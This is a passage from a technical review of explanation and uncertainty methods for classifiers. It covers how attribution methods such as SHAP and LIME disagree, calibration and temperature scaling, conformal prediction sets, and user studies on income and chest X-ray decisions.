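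The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

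Agreement was worse on text. For a classifier of news stories, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Someone who chooses by intuition can discard the explanation that might have exposed a mistake. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring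 which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods may measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats attribution methods as simple approximations of the model around one case. It includes a proof that an approximation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in some other, unless a simple model could match the classifier everywhere. Two methods that use different neighbourhoods can therefore give different explanations, each accurate in its own neighbourhood.

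Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This removes a source of confusion, but two methods that agree can both describe a wrong prediction. Agreement that developers trained into the model is also weak evidence that either method is right.

All of this assumes that the classifier's supplier is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest supplier can build a classifier that discriminates by race or gender while its explanations look harmless. It also showed that LIME is easier to fool than SHAP.

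### What an attribution cannot establish

Even when the supplier is honest and uses a single method, a user may not be able to infer from SHAP values how the model behaves near a case, for example whether its output would rise if one feature rose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, SHAP can leave the user no better off than guessing about this behaviour.

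A classifier with a single feature, such as blood glucose, shows why. SHAP gives glucose the whole difference between the prediction and the average, say 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Two such classifiers could both output 0.90 for this patient and 0.40 on average, even if one's output rises with glucose around the patient's value and the other's falls. Their SHAP bars would be identical, so the doctor couldn't tell from the bar which classifier was in use. The general proof constructs such pairs for any attribution and any two kinds of local behaviour.

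Formally, the user runs a test that looks only at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses about the model. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates of correct decisions that the test can guarantee under each hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

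The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the method's attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the case being explained. Second, the reference cases must include some outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. Third, the possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and most attribution methods work.

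It is also a worst-case result. The user fails because attributions would mislead them about some possible model, but models trained on real data might rarely be like that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient sometimes did much better, probably because they focus on the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

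Working from different assumptions, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even with exactly computed values, but informative for sufficiently shallow ones. They blame the models' complexity rather than bad explanation methods, and suspect that explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

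*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it recommends giving a single number to the whole group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about rankings. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on either one, so no fixed ranking of the two can be accurate for all of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked. A hospital that retrains its classifier every year might see the top-ranked feature switch from one blood value to another even though the predictions hardly change.

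### The case for imperfect explanations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that critics expect too much of explanations. Scientists often learn from simplified models they know to be partly false, and an attribution can be useful in the same way if it suggests a hypothesis that someone then tests. In Oh's view, an explanation doesn't have to reproduce everything that happens inside the model, as long as the method has proved reliable for the task. Oh also takes the results of Bilodeau and colleagues as an argument for methods designed for particular tasks.

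The impossibility results are compatible with this reply. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in debugging or exploratory work, and suggest adding information about how stable the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. For example, one can test whether a model responds to a watermark by changing the watermark and checking the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This method answers the question directly, but the user needs a specific question and access to the model. The wolf experiment also shows that people can learn something true from an attribution even when no theorem guarantees it.

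Oh's defence, though, concerns scientific research and depends on testing the explanation afterwards. A biologist who sees an unexpected gene at the top of a SHAP ranking can run an experiment. A doctor deciding whether to change a dose this afternoon could order another blood test, but that would test the prediction rather than the explanation, and she could have ordered it without the explanation. The explanation is useful to her only if it helps her decide which predictions need checking.

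### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead someone who draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The study used a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough to explain exactly, to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease.

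Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction would change with two of the features, a description of a small change that would turn a high-risk prediction into a low-risk one, and the model itself, shown as a formula or a tree. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true. For instance, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

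When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants judged it correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the suggested change and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse at recognising when the explanation did not give enough information. The best result was 39%, for the suggested change, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. The map and the bar chart, which participants understood best, were also among the most misleading.

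The low figures may partly reflect the format, since some people may avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. The bar chart also described the whole model, so it was not a SHAP explanation of one prediction. Because the researchers explained only correct predictions, the study can't show whether such misreadings make people accept errors. It does suggest that ordinary readers readily use a feature's bar to infer the effect of changing that feature, an inference Bilodeau and colleagues warn against.

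Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that the question could not be answered from the explanation. When the explanation did contain the answer, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. A reader's confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to whether they have read the bars correctly, but a poor guide to whether the bars contain the information they need.

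## Image classifiers whose probabilities were too high

SHAP divides a score among the features but doesn't test whether the score is right. Developers can test it by comparing a classifier's scores with its results on cases whose correct class they know. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this comparison for the leading image networks of the time and found that scores were often well above accuracy. This surprised them because research from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks.

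"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an older five-layer design, was right 55% of the time, and the probability it gave its predicted class was close to that on average. A ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate, at 72%, but its average probability was much higher than its accuracy.

### Where a score comes from

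A neural network calculates a number for each class, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*).

Here *zₖ* is the logit for class *k*, and the sum is over all classes. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by the total gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts "cat" with a score of 0.84.

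Softmax makes a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that 84% of the predictions given a probability of 84% are right. The voting of the trees in a random forest doesn't ensure this either.

Guo and colleagues suggest how scores become too high during training. A network learns by reducing a penalty, which for each training picture is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class. Even after the network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by raising its scores. It then gives similarly high scores to new pictures, on which it makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on the same pictures rose. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a technique that discourages large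 weights. The researchers did not claim to have shown that these choices caused the problem.

### Measuring the gap

A *reliability diagram* shows how closely a classifier's scores match its accuracy. To draw one, a developer sorts test cases into bins by score and plots each bin's accuracy against its average score. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The table shows the calculation for 100 made-up pictures.

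| Scores in the bin | Pictures | Average score | Predicted correctly | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.10.

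This classifier's scores are therefore off by 10 percentage points on average. In the 2017 tests, which used 15 bins, this average error was typically 4 to 10 points, but it was 16.5 for the 110-layer ResNet.

Calibration error is an average across bins, so it can be small even when predicted probability and accuracy differ greatly in one bin. After the researchers recalibrated two networks for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the average error was below 2 points, but the worst bin was still off by 12. The worst-bin figure is unreliable when a bin contains few cases.

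### Repairing the scores

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "cat" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Developers choose the value of *T* that gives the smallest average penalty on pictures they held back from training. A value above 1 lowers the highest score, and a value below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

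| Network and data, 2017 | Error rate | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, 200 bird species | 22.5% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Text network, 20 kinds of news article | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

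*Isotonic regression* instead learns a step function that converts old scores into new ones and never decreases. If its steps matched the bins for the 100 pictures above, it would replace scores around 0.55 with 0.50, those around 0.70 with 0.60, and those around 0.94 with 0.82. If the classifier had been right on only 12 of the 30 pictures in the middle bin, its accuracy there would be 0.40, lower than in the bin below. The method would then merge the two bins and give all 50 pictures a score of 22/50, or 0.44.

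The staircase can correct errors of almost any shape, but it can also fit random variation in a small sample. On the 110-layer ResNet, it reduced the calibration error only to 5.0%, compared with 1.3% for temperature scaling. With more than two classes, the staircase can also change the predicted class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective fix to apply after training.

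With two classes, neither method reverses the order of two predictions' scores, though isotonic regression can make them equal. A doctor who has time to double-check only the ten least certain predictions would therefore check mostly the same patients before and after the correction, but afterwards she would have a better idea of how many mistakes to expect.

Both methods also treat one recorded label per case as the truth. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this fails when annotators disagree. If seven of ten radiologists see pneumonia on a scan and the record says "pneumonia", a classifier can give such scans a score of 0.99 and count as well calibrated, although three in ten radiologists would reject the label.

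### Newer models err in both directions

Some newer image classifiers instead give probabilities that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent networks with three older designs and found that the recent ones gave probabilities below their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4%. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%.

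The researchers note that scores that are too low may be safer in medicine than scores that are too high. However, low scores could also lead a doctor to overrule good predictions. A hospital also cannot assume that a design that is well calibrated on ImageNet will be so on its own scans. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas, were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

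Models that answer questions about pictures in words can also state their confidence in words. Unlike a softmax score, the model generates this figure as part of its answer. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested general-purpose and text-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1, and found that most had calibration errors above 25% in most settings and were overconfident. Models trained to reason about images did better. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier studies had found that training on human feedback consistently worsens calibration, and that models may report almost 100% confidence in objects that aren't in the picture.

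For tabular data, such as blood values, the score depends heavily on the kind of model. The simplified random forest in the previous section gave high scores in a region where the two classes were evenly mixed. Developers can apply isotonic regression to such a model too, because the method needs only the scores and the correct labels.

### What a calibrated score can hide

A classifier's scores can be calibrated overall even if it is less accurate for one group than they suggest, as in the earlier example of patients with kidney disease. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.8, and the classifier is right for 48 of the 50 in one group and 32 of the 50 in the other. A doctor who could double-check 50 patients would find 18 of the 20 errors by checking the second group, but only about 10 by choosing patients at random.

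Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't correct this, because they would give both groups the same new score. A correction has to use something besides the score, such as the patient's age. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses *multicalibration*, which adjusts scores until they are calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. The paper describes it as impractical for many tasks with more than a few classes because it requires so much data. Developers can also leave the score unchanged and tell the user how accurate the classifier is on similar cases.

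A calibrated score may also fail to separate right predictions from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could give every case a score of 0.8 and have a calibration error of zero. The usual measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For this classifier it is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

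*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that an AI assistant can make up for lower accuracy if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well. In its experiment, people judged which colour of dot was most common in a moving display, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own answer. Four of the AI assistants were right 66% of the time but differed in separation. A fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its separation was 0.99. The fifth could be more useful because a user who followed it when it was confident, and was right half the time on the rest, would be right in about 77% of cases. An assistant that was right 66% of the time and always equally confident would give the user no indication of when to overrule it.

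Calibration can also worsen when the data change. Hekler and colleagues tested their networks on 95 altered versions of the ImageNet test pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones. As the damage increased, scores rose relative to accuracy. The older networks became more overconfident, while the newer ones at first became better calibrated because their scores had been too low. Temperature scaling removed this initial underconfidence. On the two most severe levels of damage, EVA, one of the newer networks, had a calibration error 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points larger with temperature scaling than without it. A hospital that calibrates a classifier on clean scans and then installs a noisier scanner could have the same problem, with no sign of it on the screen.

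Scores can be especially misleading far from the training data. Suppose a two-class model has a single feature and was trained on patients whose values lie between −2 and 2. If the difference between the two logits is twice the feature's value, a patient with a value of 1 gets a score of 0.88. A patient with a value of 5 gets 0.99995, although no patient in the training data had a value above 2. The score depends on how far the patient is from the boundary between the classes, not on how many training patients had similar values. Softmax also divides all the probability among the classes the model was trained on, so a classifier trained on cats, dogs and foxes has to divide it among those three even for a picture of a bus.

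### Two accurate models, two probabilities

Even two calibrated models with the same accuracy can give the same person very different probabilities. Suppose 400 patients take two blood tests, A and B.

| Test A | Test B | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 100 | 90 |
| Positive | Negative | 100 | 50 |
| Negative | Positive | 100 | 50 |
| Negative | Negative | 100 | 10 |

One model uses only test A. Of the 200 patients with a positive result, 140 are ill, so the model gives each of them a 70% probability of illness, and it gives everyone else 30%. Another model uses only test B and gives the same two probabilities. Both models are right 70% of the time, and both are perfectly calibrated. But for a patient who is positive on A and negative on B, the first model gives a 70% probability of illness and the second gives 30%.

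Both models calculated their probabilities correctly, but they group patients differently. Each probability describes the patients that the model can't distinguish from this one. A model that used both tests would give this patient 50%. Real models usually share most of their inputs, but they can still give different probabilities because of small choices in training, such as a neural network's random starting values. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. A doctor who sees only one model's output can't tell whether an equally good model would give the patient a different probability. Developers can find out by training several models and comparing their outputs for the same patient.

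### Prediction sets

A list of several possible classes can also show a classifier's uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists so that a chosen share of them, such as 80% or 95%, contain the correct class. It works with any classifier, even one with poorly calibrated scores.

The developer needs some labelled cases that the classifier did not learn from. For each one, the method calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A large value means that the correct class looked unlikely. Suppose there are nine such cases, with these values in order:

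0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

For *n* cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold is the value in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With nine cases and an error rate of 20%, this is position 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70. The set for a new picture then contains every class whose value is at most 0.70, and therefore whose probability is at least 0.30. A picture with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" gets the set {cat}, and one with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets {cat, dog}.

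The guarantee requires that the new picture come from the same source as the nine old ones. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old value. Whenever it is no larger, the set contains the correct class.

This 80% is an average over many pictures and many possible samples of old cases, not a probability for one person. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) concludes that a patient whose set at the 95% level contains diseases B and D has one of the two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. The sets might contain the right disease for 99% of common cases and 70% of unusual ones, and this patient could be an unusual case. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual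 without further assumptions about the data. Developers can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance by setting a separate threshold for each, but this takes more data.

A weak classifier can satisfy the guarantee by producing larger sets. *MRC-Net*, a paper on recognising plant diseases, describes a classifier that was right on only 39% of photographs taken in natural settings. Its sets still contained the correct disease 91% of the time, because they listed 2.7 diseases on average. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

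Sets also leave out how likely each label is. The set {B, D} doesn't show whether B is slightly or vastly more likely than D. For a two-class problem such as decompensation, a set usually contains either one label, which amounts to a prediction, or both, which amounts to "don't know".

### Do prediction sets help people?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with lists of fixed length on all three tasks tested. The experiment randomly assigned 450 people to one task and one kind of help: none, the classifier's three most likely classes, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct class about equally often. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or sorted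 names in Wikipedia sentences by type.

On emotions, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The classifier alone was right 67.2% of the time, and it was also more accurate than the assisted participants at sorting names. Photographs were the only task on which people with sets did better than both the classifier and people without help, which is called complementary performance. Sets helped most when they contained a single class, so much of the benefit came from cases where the classifier was confident. For several kinds of object that the classifier recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. Participants did not see scores, so the experiment can't show whether sets work better than calibrated probabilities.

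Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with ordinary softmax scores in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants chose among 1,000 classes and saw no prediction, the top prediction with its score, the top ten with their scores, or a conformal set. On easy pictures, sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. When the researchers blurred easy pictures or covered them with artificial snow or frost, participants were right 89.6% of the time with the top prediction and 79.5% with sets.

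Sets did better on damaged pictures that were hard for the classifier. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Hard, damaged pictures | No prediction | Top prediction | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (30 classes on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (91 classes on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The classifier's top prediction was almost always wrong on these pictures, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. Sets avoided this harm, but where they were longest they were no better than showing no prediction. The result may also somewhat overstate the benefit of sets. The researchers identified hard pictures using the correct labels, which a real user wouldn't have, and the sets they showed for these pictures contained the right class 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover damaged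 pictures, and in other samples the sets contained the right class nearer 80% of the time.

Forcing people to choose from the set may help more than letting them look elsewhere. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy pictures into 16 classes. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. At every error rate that gave competitive results, people who had to pick from the set were more accurate than those who could also answer "Other" and choose a different class. But when the set lacks the correct class, the stricter system guarantees a mistake, even if the user knows the answer. The experiment used everyday objects and no specialists, so it is weak evidence for restricting doctors to the set.

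More recent work tries to adapt the sets to their users. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses the answers from that experiment to learn when to show or withhold a set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an algorithm that builds sets step by step. People were more accurate with these sets than with standard conformal sets.

Making the guarantee hold separately for each group can make the benefit of prediction sets less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomised trials on three tasks and found that sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and that sets with equal coverage for every group widened the difference. To reach the same coverage on a group that is difficult to classify, the method has to list more classes,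 and people choose less accurately from longer lists. The researchers recommend making the sets equally long on average instead, although the sets for the difficult group will then omit the correct class more often.

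## Confidence scores in income prediction and chest radiology

Even a calibrated score helps only if users take it into account and make better decisions as a result. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions by asking participants to guess whether an American in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, a task at which people were not much worse than the model.

### High scores persuaded people

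The researchers recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each profile listed eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Few participants knew much about incomes in 1994, so another column showed how many in ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000, such as five in ten for executives and managers. After 20 practice profiles, participants judged 40 more. They first made their own prediction, then saw information from the model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right choice and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

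Half the participants saw the score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. They also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction or had to accept or refuse it unseen, and whether the model's inputs included the person's marital status. This made eight combinations, with nine participants in each.

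With two classes, a score can't be lower than 50%. The researchers divided the range from 50% to 100% into five equal bands and drew eight profiles from each, so participants saw uncertain predictions more often than in an ordinary sample. The model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test data but 75% of the time on these profiles. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

The study measured reliance mainly by how often participants switched to the model's prediction when it differed from theirs, or how often they accepted the prediction if they couldn't see it. Without scores, this share was about the same whether the model's confidence was close to certainty or close to chance. Showing scores made participants follow the model much more often when the score was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less often when it was below 60%. This difference in effect across score levels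 is very unlikely to be due to chance (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). Participants accepted more predictions when the score was high even if they couldn't see the predictions.

But their final decisions did not become significantly more accurate, and participants did not beat the model on the profiles with low scores, where the researchers had expected them to. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit, because each half of the participants made only 1,440 decisions. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about three percentage points.

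### Knowing when to doubt is not knowing the answer

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't improve decisions because the same profiles were hard for both people and the model. When the score was high, participants had usually already reached the same answer as the model, so there were few mistakes for it to correct. When the score was low, participants had good reason to doubt the model, but their own predictions were still less accurate, as they were at every score level, though the gap was smaller at low scores.

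Suppose the model gives a profile a score of 0.55, participants are right about such profiles 53% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

0.55 × 0.47 / (0.55 × 0.47 + 0.45 × 0.53) = 0.52.

With two classes, a low score indicates that the model's label is doubtful but still slightly more likely to be correct than the other label. A participant who overrules the model in these cases will therefore be wrong slightly more often than right, unless they have information that the model doesn't.

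The researchers had tried to give some participants such knowledge by withholding marital status from the model and highlighting it on the screen. This did not significantly change how often people followed the model. The advantage was probably too small to matter, since the model was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it.

### Nine people and a bar chart

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart of Shapley values for the eight facts. They compared the nine participants with two groups of nine from the first experiment, who had seen the prediction either alone or with its score.

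People who saw the bars followed the model about equally often at every score level, much like those who saw only the prediction. Overall switching did not differ significantly between these two groups (p = 0.66), and people who saw scores switched more often than either. Final accuracy was lower with the bars, but the differences among the three groups were not significant (p = 0.457).

Nine people are far too few to show that the bars had no effect. They made 360 decisions, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy between two groups would be at least six percentage points. For a measure that varies from person to person, such as the switching rate, a comparison of two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. The researchers also recruited the nine separately instead of assigning people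 to the three groups at random. The comparison between bars and scores is more informative. The effect of scores was large enough to show up in groups this small, so an equally large effect of the bars would probably have shown up too.

The participants could in principle have worked out the score from the bars, because the model's confidence is low when the bars pointing towards a high income and those pointing towards a low one nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning didn't add up the bars and instead checked whether the longest ones made sense. In two examples with low scores, marital status stood out as the main reason for predicting a high income. That is a sensible reason, and it would often appear in confident predictions too. Like the random forest's confident mistakes, these examples show that a feature can stand out even when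 a prediction is unreliable.

### When people and the model struggle with different cases

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, used the same census data but chose profiles that were not always equally hard for people and the model. Both were likely to be confident about a quarter of the profiles, neither about another quarter, and only one about the remaining half. They raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation and avoided profiles that reflected outdated social patterns. The model classified 75% of the profiles correctly, and the 112 participants were about as accurate without help.

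Participants who saw the prediction and its score became significantly more accurate than either they or the model had been alone. Zhang and colleagues had not found such complementary performance. The gain in accuracy came from profiles on which the participant was unsure and the model's score was high. When participants were sure and the score was low, they mostly kept their own answers, and their accuracy hardly changed.

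This fits the explanation that scores help when people and models have different weaknesses. But the scores can't explain the whole gain, because participants who saw the prediction without a score also improved on their own accuracy, though they did not significantly beat the model. A group that also saw SHAP explanations and further accuracy figures did not improve significantly, perhaps because its members were already more accurate before receiving any help. When both they and the model were confident, their accuracy fell slightly, which Papantonis and Belle interpret as a sign of over-reliance.

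### Radiologists who knew more than the classifier

Experts who have information the classifier lacks provide a stronger test of the explanation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The paper first appeared in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.

The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The classifier, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 such images and gave a probability for each of several findings, using only the image. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough,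 but without a cough it could be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the patient's history, with the classifier's probabilities, or with both. Most participants read X-rays of 60 patients, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier probabilities. A last group of 35 read X-rays of 50 patients, first without the classifier and then with it. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

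Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai Hospital to judge every patient. They counted a finding as present if the five radiologists' average probability was above 50%. By this standard, the classifier was better than 78% of the participants at ranking patients with a finding above those without. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the classifier's probability would have done even better. But the classifier's lead depends on the standard. When the researchers instead used the average judgement of the other participants, the classifier beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

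The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (the cloudy patch just described) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the radiologists' probabilities. Error is the average distance between the probability and the Mount Sinai verdict, which is counted as 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent.

| | Distance from the classifier's probability | Error |
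|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Change from seeing the classifier's probability | −0.040 | +0.003 |
| Change from seeing the clinical history | −0.001 | −0.009 |

The radiologists used the classifier, because their probabilities moved towards its probabilities, but they did not become more accurate. The estimated average effect of 0.003 has a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect could be a slight harm or a small benefit, but probably not an improvement of more than about 2%. This estimate is much more precise than those from the income experiments. The clinical history reduced errors by 4%, so it gave the radiologists useful information that the classifier lacked. Yet the classifier helped them no more when they had the history than when they didn't.

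So complementary knowledge was not enough to make the classifier's help useful on average.

### Confident and uncertain probabilities

On average, two opposing effects nearly cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw that the classifier gave a finding a probability below 20%, which is a confident prediction that the finding is absent. Seeing a probability in the middle of the range made them less accurate, and they made more wrong recommendations. Very few patients had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident predictions that a finding is present.

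The classifier's effect also depended on how confident the radiologists were without it. It helped when they were unsure and did harm when they were confident that a finding was absent.

On cases where the classifier was uncertain, radiologists working alone were more accurate than the classifier, so low scores marked the cases that a person should decide, as intended. But radiologists who saw the classifier's scores on these cases did worse than those who didn't. In the income experiment, people were no more accurate than the classifier when it was uncertain.

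Agarwal and colleagues therefore consider using the score to divide up the work instead of displaying it. In their calculations, the best arrangement leaves most cases either to the classifier alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, and only a few go to a radiologist with the classifier's help. When they assumed that missing a finding is very harmful, radiologists would decide about half the cases. These results depend on radiologists continuing to use probabilities as they did in the experiment. The participants had seen only 50 example patients with the classifier's output beforehand, and longer experience or better training might change the results.

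### One update, step by step

Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly, because they could always ignore it. So the radiologists must have combined the evidence wrongly. To find out how, the researchers compared what radiologists reported about the same patient with and without the classifier.

The calculation uses odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. By Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their current odds by the strength of the new evidence, called the likelihood ratio. This is how much more often such evidence turns up when the finding is present than when it is absent. The researchers fitted a version with two weights:

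log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that accounted for what they had already learned from their own reading.

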